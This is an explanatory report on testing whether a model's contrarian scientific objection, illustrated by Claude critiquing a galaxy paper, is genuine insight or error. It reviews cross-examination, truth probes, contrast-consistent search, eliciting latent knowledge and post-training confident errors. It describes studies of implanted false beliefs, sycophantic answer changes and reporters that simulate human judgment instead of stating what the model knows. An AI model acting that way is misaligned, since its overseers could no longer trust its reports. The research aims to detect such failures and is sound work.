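The astrophysicist can cross-examine Claude about its objection to the galaxy paper. She asks each question below several times in new conversations, without mentioning the objection.

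| If the objection is right | Question | Conflicting answer |
|---|---|---|
| The calibrations give clearly different values for the same galaxy. | "How much do the common calibrations disagree about one galaxy?" | "Hardly at all." |
| The comparison used different calibrations for near and distant galaxies. | "Which calibration did each set of observations use?" | "They all used the same one." |
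| A single calibration would move the observed trend away from the simulated one. | "How would the trend over cosmic time change under one calibration?" | "It would stay about the same." |
| Measurements that avoid these calibrations also disagree with the simulations. | "How do measurements based on gas temperature compare with the simulations?" | "They agree well." |

She can also ask for probabilities. If Claude gives the objection an 80% chance of being true but the first implication only 50%, its estimates are inconsistent, because a claim cannot be more probable than something it implies.

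The first three implications are parts of the objection itself, so denying any of them contradicts it. The fourth follows less strictly, because temperature-based measurements have errors of their own and might match the simulations by chance. A conflict there would be a reason to investigate but, unlike a violation of Fluri and colleagues' rules, would not prove an error.

### Deciding which statement is wrong

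Suppose Claude says in a new conversation that temperature-based measurements agree well with the simulations. This answer conflicts with the objection, but either could be wrong. The more reliable the answer is, the more the conflict should count against the objection.

Say the objection initially has a 10% chance of being right, and Claude's answers about such measurements are right 90% of the time. If the two statements cannot both be true and are otherwise independent, the objection's chance falls to:

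(0.1 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

If those answers are right only 60% of the time, the chance falls to 4.3%.

A genuine insight may be especially likely to cause such conflicts. Claude learned about galaxies largely from a literature that accepts the match, so its ordinary answers will often reflect that view. If a mistake in the field has affected several results, a correct objection will contradict what Claude has learned about all of them. The tester should show Claude the conflict and ask it to explain, because if Claude drops the objection without giving reasons, it may only be deferring.

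A lack of contradictions is also hard to interpret. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude that hallucination detection methods detect "consistency, not correctness". *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a guessing game in which a model secretly chooses an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The model's internal choice can drift to another object while all its answers remain consistent.

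### Whether more questions make a false account harder to keep up

Defenders of cross-examination can reply that a false account is harder to maintain the more independent implications it has. If a well-grounded claim has a 95% chance of surviving each question and an arbitrary one has a 50% chance, the arbitrary claim's chance of surviving all of them falls much faster with each added question.

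This calculation assumes that every wrong claim is arbitrary. Some wrong claims may belong to a coherent false account, for example because the model learned the error together with its consequences. Such claims pass each question as often as true ones. The last two columns show how many times more likely a well-grounded claim is to pass than a wrong one, first if all wrong claims are arbitrary and then if a fifth are coherent.

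| Questions | Well-grounded claim passes all | Arbitrary claim passes all | Ratio if no wrong claims are coherent | Ratio if a fifth are coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 81% | 6% | 13 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.1% | 613 | 5.0 |

If a fifth of wrong claims are coherent, the ratio can never exceed five, however many questions the tester asks.

Andrews and Sarkar's experiments partly support the reply. With the number of events held constant, GPT-OSS-120B contradicted itself more when the events had closer logical links. But it was the most consistent of the 15 models, so close links can expose contradictions even in comparatively good forecasts.

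Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested the reply more directly by giving models false beliefs. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated a false claim as true. They did this separately for 24 claims, including that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked each model about the claim's consequences without mentioning the claim itself, and had Claude Sonnet 4 point out contradictions in its answers over four rounds of debate.

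Most of the false beliefs held up under cross-examination. The models applied them when answering indirect questions, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance costs, and when challenged, often defended them with details from the training documents. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were weaker. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse-cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

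The reply therefore works best when a false claim conflicts with many facts that the model learned separately. A false claim about galaxy calibrations may conflict with few such facts because the subject is narrow and technical. The artificial documents also supplied the background and consequences of each false claim, so the models did not have to invent a coherent account. Beliefs that depend on a prompt are easier to break. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models trained to accept false facts from a prompt did not keep them through several rounds of objections.

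Even a coherent false account gives the tester more statements to check. Cohen and colleagues read 96 of their examinations and found that, in about 80% of those where the examiner accepted a false claim, the model had also answered at least one question incorrectly. In one examination, the model supported its claim that an octahedron has eight vertices by repeating the number and adding that three edges meet at each one. An octahedron has six vertices, and four edges meet at each. The model's answers agreed with each other, but checking a geometry book would have revealed both mistakes. Similarly, if Claude says which calibration each set of observations used, the astrophysicist can look it up in the papers.

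## Reading a model's internal representation of truth

Cross-examination and the earlier tests use only what the model writes. A tester who can run the model on her own computers can also examine the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. If those numbers let her tell true statements from false ones, she might be able to detect a false answer that is coherent and stable, or find support for a true one that the model gives only occasionally. Outsiders can examine these numbers in open models such as Llama, but not in Claude, so the astrophysicist would need Anthropic's help.

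### From activations to a score

A language model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations. In Llama 3.3 70B, each list contains 8,192 numbers. A linear truth probe turns one such list, h, into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The probe multiplies each activation by its own weight, adds the products and a constant b, and uses the function σ to convert the total to a score between 0 and 1. With activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −1, and b = −0.2, the total is 0.6 and the score is about 0.65.

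To find the weights, a researcher collects statements she knows to be true or false, such as "A triangle has three sides", and records the model's activations for each. She then adjusts w and b, leaving the model itself unchanged, until true statements score close to 1 and false ones close to 0. A simpler method subtracts the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones and uses the difference as w. Either way, the weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction.

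Azaria and Mitchell trained an early classifier of this kind in 2023, although theirs was not linear. Marks and Tegmark argued the same year that models represent truth linearly, so a single direction is enough to separate true statements from false ones.

### Whether the direction carries over to new statements

A probe for contrarian claims has to learn from other kinds of statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that existing probes failed even after small changes. The paper's short version, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, identifies the model they used as LLaMA 30B. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) recounts that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers did not generalize to negated versions of the statements.

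One possible reason is that a probe can succeed by detecting words that belong together, such as "Paris" and "France". That pair occurs in both the true sentence "Paris is in France" and the false sentence "Paris is not in France". Contrarian claims are often negated, as in "the simulated galaxies do not match the real ones", so this failure would affect them directly.

Stronger models seem to have less of this problem. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested probes on negated statements about six topics. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B, but worked on four with Llama 3.1 8B and all six with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

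Probes transfer less well to a different kind of task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that, among probes each trained on one of several datasets, most failed on the other datasets. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, meaning that they were more than 60 degrees apart.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that both kinds of result can be right, because a model may have some truth directions that cover many domains and others that cover only one. The team trained a separate probe on Llama 3.3 70B for each of five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and also did well on the other four. But AUROC fell to about 0.55, close to guessing, on two datasets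 where the social setting mattered. In one, the model had changed its answer to match a user who claimed expertise.

A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so the failures don't mean that the information is missing. A tester who wants to detect sycophancy has to include examples of it in the training data. Post-training seems to make this more necessary, since a probe trained on factual statements reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version.

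Ying and colleagues also pushed the model's activations along the directions they had found. Pushing along the single-domain directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers, but the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The general direction may therefore carry information that the model does not use when it answers.

### Training a probe without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to train a probe when nobody knows the answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It has four steps:

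1. The researcher writes each question with both answers, for example x⁺ = "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ = "Are cats mammals? No".
2. The model processes both texts, and the researcher records the activations.
3. She subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
4. She trains a linear probe p to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

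[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so on its own it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything. The second term penalises that, because it is small only when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. Without the first term, the probe could give both answers a probability of zero.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
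|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The top two rows have the same loss, so the loss can't distinguish a probe that gets every question right from one that gets every question wrong. Burns and colleagues took whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions, which requires an answer key. They also describe a way to choose between the readings without an answer key, using statements joined by "and".

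"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports tests of CCS on six models, all from 2022 or earlier, and ten sets of questions. When one model that had trained on most of the questions was left out, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Starting prompts with wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations still separated right from wrong when its output had become less reliable. This evidence comes from a single model, because the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the others.

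### Other features that satisfy the same loss

The case for CCS assumes that few features besides truth are consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 whenever the question mentions galaxies, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, although the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is true.

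The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can represent every such property or that training will find it. So the researchers, led by Sebastian Farquhar, who later led the *Nature* study of semantic entropy, ran experiments. They had Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the unsupervised probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the probes had learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" instead.

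Another version of the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on reviews, and said that everyone agrees with her. It gave a randomly chosen opinion of each review as hers, and the probes then predicted that opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. But the set-up is uncomfortably close to a contrarian claim, where the model also has information about what the experts think.

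In a subtler version, Alice never gave an opinion on the text being tested. In earlier examples, she had answered correctly except about companies, where she always gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, although they differed from the other probes only in their random starting weights. A tester should therefore train several probes and check that they agree, just as when resampling an answer.

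Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS made much the same predictions as principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction along which data vary most and ignores consistency. The loss may contribute little to CCS's success, most of which may come from comparing "Yes" and "No" texts.

### Repairs and a stress test

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes removing such distractions by grouping similar pairs of activations and normalising each group separately, so that a feature like "Banana" no longer stands out. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried this method in a limited way in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and did not think it changed their mostly negative conclusions.

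They tested how well a range of methods, including CCS and probes trained on labelled easy statements, could recognise correct solutions to school maths problems using the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution cut the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. On political statements, almost every method followed the speaker's political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the question in the prompt was about correctness.

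The model may also be unable to answer some contrarian questions. To imitate this, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer, this time using Llama 3.1 70B. A good method would have given the opinions scores near the middle. For every method without the right labels, less than 60% of the variation in scores came from the maths, so the opinions received scores almost as confident as the maths solutions did. A confident score for the galaxy objection could likewise come from a model that has no answer to the question.

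The tester may not notice any of these failures. Canavan and colleagues point out that unsupervised methods are most useful where no answer key exists, and without one, a bad probe's scores look just like a good probe's.

### Labels that predict each other

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation, which looks for a consistent set of answers instead of a direction in the activations. The method searches for true-or-false labels for a set of unlabelled claims. The labels shouldn't contradict each other, and the model should assign each one a high probability when given all the other claims with their labels. Researchers can then train the model on these labels.

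One test gave the model pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which post the man had written. Five people scored 60% on 100 test pairs, while the method scored 80%, as high as training on the correct labels. The human labels were perfectly consistent but often wrong. The result shows that the method can recover something a model has learned but people cannot judge well.

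Wen and colleagues also designed a task that the method was bound to fail. They defined the best poems as those containing the word "sun". The method did no better than guessing, because it finds concepts that are already prominent in the model, and nothing in the model's training connected that word with quality.

For a contrarian claim, the prominent concept might be what the field accepts rather than what is true. The accepted views in a field form a coherent set, and a model that has learned the literature can predict one from another. Labelling claims by what astronomers believe could therefore score at least as well as labelling them by whether they are true. Wen and colleagues did not test this. Canavan and colleagues tested a related method that needs less compute, and on the political statements it also tracked political leaning.

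### Predicting semantic entropy in one pass

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's answers would vary if resampled, a more modest target than truth. For each question, they recorded the activations from one answer, then drew ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed their semantic entropy. They labelled each question as high or low in entropy and trained the probe to predict the label from the activations. Once trained, the probe needs only one run of the model instead of ten. It can also work from the activations at the end of the question, before the model has written anything.

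The method doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers, which makes it attractive for assessing contrarian claims. In tests on models including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, the probes generalized to new question sets better than probes trained to predict correctness, but they did not perform as well as semantic entropy computed from sampled answers.

These probes also have the same limitations as semantic entropy. Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss a misconception that the model always repeats and flag a correct new idea that the model rarely finds. Probing takes less computation than resampling, but it is no better at telling stable errors from knowledge.

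### Confident errors from a misleading passage

A model's uncertainty can fall when it gives wrong answers. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) asked three open models (Fanar1-9B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B) the same questions with no supporting passage, with a correct passage and with a misleading passage written by GPT-4.1 mini. They sampled 15 answers to each question in each condition. For many questions, almost none of the 15 answers given with the misleading passage were correct.

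To measure uncertainty, the researchers took the raw scores (logits) that the model gives its K leading candidates for the next token. They added 1 to each score and divided K by the total. With two candidates, scores of 10 and 8 give 2/20 = 0.10, while scores of 30 and 20 give 2/52, or about 0.04, so higher scores mean less uncertainty. They then selected the questions that a model mostly answered correctly on its own but mostly got wrong with the misleading passage. In the most confident parts of the answers, uncertainty tended to be lower with the passage than without it.

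The prompt partly explains this result, because it instructed the models to answer strictly from the sources provided. A model that repeated the false passage was following instructions and may still have represented the right answer internally. For the astrophysicist, a critical review article in the prompt can act like a hint from the user, and a confident, stable answer may just be repeating the article.

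Zhou and colleagues also trained probes to predict which answers were correct. The table compares one of these probes, which averages the activations of several tokens, with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and TriviaQA contains ordinary trivia questions.

| Model | TruthfulQA: token probabilities | TruthfulQA: probe | TriviaQA: token probabilities | TriviaQA: probe |
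|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9B | 0.597 | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.765 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.591 | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.786 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.545 | 0.733 | 0.806 | 0.818 |

The AUROC values are almost equal on trivia, but the probe's is much higher on misconceptions, where a model's confidence is a poor guide. These figures come from plain questions, so they don't show that the probe would catch errors caused by a misleading passage. They do suggest that a probe trained on labelled examples can detect some stable errors that measures of uncertainty miss. However, labelling TruthfulQA required knowing which beliefs were misconceptions, and nobody could have supplied the right label for a misconception that experts themselves hold.

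### What people would say and what the model has worked out

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this difficulty with a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the picture looks fine. The AI's prediction depends on what really happened, so the information must be somewhere inside the AI. The owners train an extra part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

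The owners can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer. This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator translates the AI's internal information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. Because the person is right in the training cases, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading, which is when the owners most need the truth. If the owners' training answers contain mistakes, the human simulator fits them better because it reproduces the mistakes.

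A truth probe has the same ambiguity. Researchers train it on statements that people accept as true or reject as false, so it may track either what the model represents as true or what people accept. These match for statements about triangles and capital cities, but they differ for a genuine insight that experts don't yet accept. A probe that works as a direct translator would score the insight high, while one that simulates expert opinion would score it low.

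A low score is therefore weak evidence against a contrarian claim. Suppose the galaxy objection has a 10% chance of being right, and the probe is equally likely to be a perfect translator or a perfect simulator of expert opinion. After a low score, the objection still has a chance of:

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3%

If the astrophysicist knew that the probe was a perfect translator, the chance would be zero. A high score seems more informative, because a simulator of expert opinion would not produce it. But the probe might instead simulate a reader persuaded by Claude's argument, or follow an opinion in the prompt as it did with Alice. Giving the probe the claim without the argument or anyone's opinion is safer.

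Unsupervised methods don't need human labels, but they still have this problem. Farquhar and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper that a model trained to predict text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Those beliefs are also consistent under negation, so adding more consistency rules to the loss might still not single out the model's own knowledge. Burns has suggested there may be only a few such truth-like features, in which case researchers could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many, but neither side has counted them.

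One proposed way to favour the direct translator, discussed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to reward a reporter whose answers respond more to changes in the AI's internal state. The centre's counterexample is a reporter that uses that state as a random seed to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, so that its answers vary with the state without describing it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, and telling it which quality applies, in the hope that it will later answer as if for an ideal evaluator. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the problem with causal diagrams. They conclude that giving answers people would judge true is a natural, though not honest, way for a trained system to generalise.

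### A test that would separate the two readings

To tell a direct translator from a human simulator, researchers need claims where expert opinion is wrong and the truth is known. They could create such claims by training a model on artificial documents, as Slocum and colleagues did to implant false beliefs.

The documents might describe several hundred invented minerals. Some would contain laboratory measurements, from which one can calculate whether each mineral dissolves in acid. Others would be textbooks in which all the experts state whether it does. For most of the minerals the textbooks would be right, but for 50 of them the experts would have made a mistake in the calculation. The researchers would then proceed as follows:

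1. They ask the model to predict new laboratory results for the 50 disputed minerals, and keep those for which its predictions follow the measurements. This shows that the model has worked out the truth.
2. They ask it what the experts believe about the same minerals, to confirm that it knows this too.
3. They train a probe only on minerals about which the textbooks are right.
4. They apply the probe to claims about the disputed minerals and calculate its AUROC, using the measurements as the answer key.

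| | Experts accept the claim | Experts reject the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The measurements support it** | Used for training | Translator: high score. Simulator: low score. |
| **The measurements refute it** | Translator: low score. Simulator: high score. | Used for training |

A perfect translator would have an AUROC of 1 and a perfect simulator an AUROC of 0. A value near 0.5 would mean that the probe matched neither, or a mixture of the two. Even a clear result would apply only to that model and kind of claim. The probe might behave differently on real astrophysics, where the model was trained on far more expert opinion than data.

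In the closest experiment, Ying and colleagues placed true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", so that the user would expect false ones. They labelled true statements as lies. A probe that followed only objective truth would therefore have an AUROC near 0, and one that followed only the user's expectation would be near 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements were close to 0.55, which matches neither. The probe trained on all the datasets together did well on this one too, so it cannot have been tracking objective truth alone.

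The statements in that experiment were ordinary facts, so the truth always matched expert opinion. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors in certain contexts and checked whether probes could still recover the right answers. Their test separates what a model outputs from what it represents internally, but people already accepted those right answers too. None of these experiments gave a model a true conclusion that the experts in its training data reject.

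## Systematic errors that stay stable

Suppose Claude's objection to the galaxy paper has held up under resampling, rewording and cross-examination. The astrophysicist can now nearly rule out confabulation, but a systematic error could have passed the same tests. How much she should trust the objection depends on how common systematic errors are among claims of this kind.

### What a pass does to the odds

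The numbers in this example are invented. Before any test, she gives the objection a 10% chance of being a genuine insight, a 50% chance of being a confabulation and a 40% chance of being a systematic error, leaving aside deliberate falsehoods and lucky guesses. Insights and systematic errors each pass the test 90% of the time, and confabulations pass 10% of the time. To update after a pass, she multiplies each starting chance by the matching pass rate, then divides each product by the sum of all three, which is 0.50.

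| | Before the test | Chance of passing | Product | After one pass | After a second, independent pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine insight | 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 18% | 20% |
| Confabulation | 50% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10% | 1% |
| Systematic error | 40% | 0.9 | 0.36 | 72% | 79% |

The test cut the chance of a confabulation from 50% to 10%. It also nearly doubled the chance of an insight, so it was worth running. But a systematic error was four times as likely as an insight before the test, and it still is:

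P(insight | pass) / P(systematic error | pass) = (0.1 / 0.4) × (0.9 / 0.9) = 1/4

More tests of this kind cannot raise the chance of an insight above 20%. To change the ratio, she needs a check that systematic errors fail more often than insights do. If insights passed such a check 80% of the time and systematic errors 20%, a pass would make the two equally likely. Recomputing the comparison from the galaxy data might be such a check.

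The example also assumes a generous pass rate for insights. A correct new idea may appear in only a few samples, as explained in the earlier discussion of voting. If insights passed only 30% of the time, a pass would lower the chance of an insight from 10% to about 7%, because most of the answers that pass would be systematic errors. With these starting chances, a pass raises the chance of an insight only if insights pass more than about 46% of the time.

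### Misconceptions and strong associations

Sebastian Farquhar, who led the semantic-entropy study, called confident, systematic failures the most dangerous ones in AI (University of Oxford, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*). The simplest source of such failures is a misconception that is widespread in the training data, but a model can also learn a stable error from texts that are all correct.

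In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted confident factual errors by small open models into four groups. In 44% of cases, the model gave an answer closely related to the right one, such as Ian Fleming instead of John le Carré as the author of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*. In 32%, it gave a more famous or typical answer, such as Saskatoon instead of Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan. In 15%, it confused contemporaries, and the remaining 9% were plausible inventions, such as a founding year for a little-known university.

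The galaxy objection could be an error of association too. If many papers warn about mixed calibrations, Claude may attach that warning to any paper that compares galaxies at different distances. It would then repeat the objection in every sample and still answer general questions about calibrations correctly. Only a question about this paper, such as which calibration each set of observations used, would expose the mistake.

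### A wrong rule and a majority vote

A model can also apply a wrong rule every time. *Beyond the Answer Key*, the study in which voting cut a model's score from 76.30% to 32.04%, tested models on worked solutions to simple equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The usual first step is to subtract 2x from both sides, but an unusual valid solution might double both sides first.

GPT-OSS 20B accepted 98% of the correct solutions in the usual form, but only 24% of those with an unusual step. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning accepted only 16% and 15% of the unusual ones. The models seem to have treated unfamiliar steps as mistakes. This error is especially harmful to contrarian conclusions, because a genuine insight may depend on a step few people have tried.

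The fall from 76.30% to 32.04% concerned only whether the final answer to the equation was right. The higher figure came from one verdict per solution at temperature zero, and the lower one from a majority vote over seven verdicts at temperature 0.3. The figures for the other two models also fell, from 72% to 34% and from 68% to 25%.

The study attributes these errors to a wrong rule applied consistently, but the figures for GPT-OSS 20B fit that explanation badly. The researchers took one vote on whether each solution was valid and another on where its first mistake was. For correct solutions with an unusual step, the first vote came out "valid" only 19% of the time, but the second came out "no mistake" 96% of the time. So in at least 77% of these cases, the votes called a solution invalid but found no mistake in it. This could happen if three of the seven verdicts found no mistake and the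 other four each named a different step, but one consistent rule would not produce such scattered verdicts.

Phi-4-Reasoning is a clearer example. After the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further on labelled solutions), it tended to accept too many solutions. In single verdicts it rejected only 35% of the unusual solutions with wrong answers, and by majority vote it rejected none, because the correct verdicts were outvoted. For a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, which had learned a better rule, voting raised accuracy at locating the first mistake in unusual solutions from 45% to 82%.

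### Confident errors after post-training

Huang and colleagues trace many stable errors to post-training, the training that turns a text-predicting base model into an assistant. They compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 short factual questions, many of them about obscure people and things. Each model gave its most probable answer. The researchers called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

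Post-training also increased the share of right answers that were confident. The last two columns below, calculated from Huang and colleagues' counts, account for this.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Increase | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base | Same share, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 times | 4% | 25% |
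| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 times | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 times | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 times | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 times | 4% | 23% |

A base model's confident answers were therefore wrong about one time in 30, while a post-trained model's were wrong between one time in nine and one time in four.

The researchers also followed one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, through post-training, using its published intermediate versions. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after training on example answers, and to 621 after training on people's or models' preferences between answers. They rose again, to 852, after training that rewarded answers a program could verify as correct.

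Part of the increase comes from the chat format, the markers and instructions that surround a user's question. LLaMA-3-8B made 18 confident errors as a base model, 637 after post-training with the chat format, and 108 after post-training without it. Dropping the format removed about 85% of the increase for LLaMA-3-8B, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 49% for Mistral-7B. These results hardly support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the changed weights explain most of the effect. The weights do matter, because even without the format the post-trained models made four to fourteen times as many confident errors as the base models. But the exact multiples are unreliable, since Qwen3-8B's total increase is 35 times in the main comparison and only 10 times in this one.

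### How often the confident errors came back

Huang and colleagues then drew ten new answers to questions that had produced confident errors. They report that 68.4% of the errors persisted for Mistral-7B and 72.3% for Qwen3-8B at temperature 0.7, compared with 44.1% and 49.5% at temperature 1. The right answer rarely replaced the wrong one, appearing only about 12% of the time for Mistral-7B even at temperature 1.

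The paper describes the 68.4% as a share of errors in one place and as a share of the new answers in another. The second reading fits the other results better. The average entropy of the ten answers was 0.782 nats. If 68.4% of the errors had zero entropy, the rest would need to average 2.47 nats, but the entropy of ten answers cannot exceed 2.30. A typical confident error therefore appeared in about seven samples out of ten.

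Much of this repetition follows from the researchers' decision to select high-confidence errors, which a model tends to repeat. If an answer has four tokens, each with probability 0.95, the model will produce it in about 81% of samples at temperature 1. The measured 44.1% is well below what the definition implies for short answers, and the paper does not explain why.

Asking again removed few of these errors. In a separate test on LLaMA-3-8B, voting over ten samples eliminated 6.8% of the confident errors. Supplying evidence worked better, but when the researchers put the correct fact into the prompt for 1,404 of Mistral-7B's confident errors, 407 stayed wrong. So a false objection may survive even when the tester shows Claude a new comparison of galaxies.

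### Which answers the 0.51 describes

*The Alignment Paradox* claims that the AUROC of semantic entropy falls from 0.78 on base models to 0.51, close to chance, on post-trained ones, but it gives no table for this claim and doesn't describe the questions. The claim comes right after a discussion of resampling confident errors, and the closest matching experiment used only confident answers, 500 wrong and 500 right for each model. In that experiment, agreement between ten samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. The 0.51 very probably describes confident answers too, but no experiment matches the 0.78.

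Even the closest match, for Qwen3-8B, has a problem. The same row of results lists the test as able to catch 95% of the wrong answers without flagging any right ones. A test that good would have an AUROC of at least 0.95, so either the 95% figure or the reported AUROC must be wrong.

Testing only confident answers would produce a low AUROC with any model. For example, if a test labels answers only as varying or stable, and 60 of 100 wrong answers vary along with 10 of 100 right ones, the AUROC is 0.75, counting ties as half. If a researcher then discards every varying answer, including the 60 errors the test could catch, the remaining answers all have the same score and the AUROC falls to 0.5, although the model has not changed.

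Farquhar and colleagues also used post-trained models in their 2024 *Nature* study, yet they found AUROC values between 0.78 and 0.81, so post-training does not always stop the test from detecting errors. Li, Dai and Li (2026) help explain the difference in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*. They measured semantic entropy on three newer post-trained models and did not select the answers for confidence.

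| | Farquhar and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Huang and colleagues, closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained models | LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, 7 to 70 billion parameters | LLaMA 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B |
| Answers tested | Not selected for confidence | Not selected for confidence | Only those with confidence of at least 0.95 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
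| Form of answer | A sentence, 96 characters on average | Phrases or sentences | Only the name asked for |
| AUROC | 0.78 to 0.81 | 0.66 to 0.78 | 0.52 and 0.54 |

Li and colleagues' values are somewhat lower than the 2024 values, perhaps because of the lower temperature, shorter answers or newer models. But they used nearly the same temperature as Huang and colleagues and still got values well above 0.51. Selecting confident answers is therefore the most likely reason for most of the drop to 0.51. Answers that are only a name may also contribute, since they leave less room for variation than sentences do, but no experiment has varied these factors separately.

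The low figure still matters to the astrophysicist because, once she has discarded every objection that varied, the remaining ones resemble Huang and colleagues' selected answers. Resampling helped her get this far, but more of it will hardly help her choose among those that remain.

### Confident errors where the model knows the answer

Some stable errors come from the setting in which the model answers, not from a lack of knowledge. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, searched for them in three steps:

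1. They kept only trivia questions and Google queries that a model answered correctly again and again.
2. They put each question into a different setting and looked for wrong answers. In one setting, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob prepare for a hard test, in a text with deliberate spelling mistakes.
3. They measured how certain the model was of each wrong answer, using token probabilities and semantic entropy.

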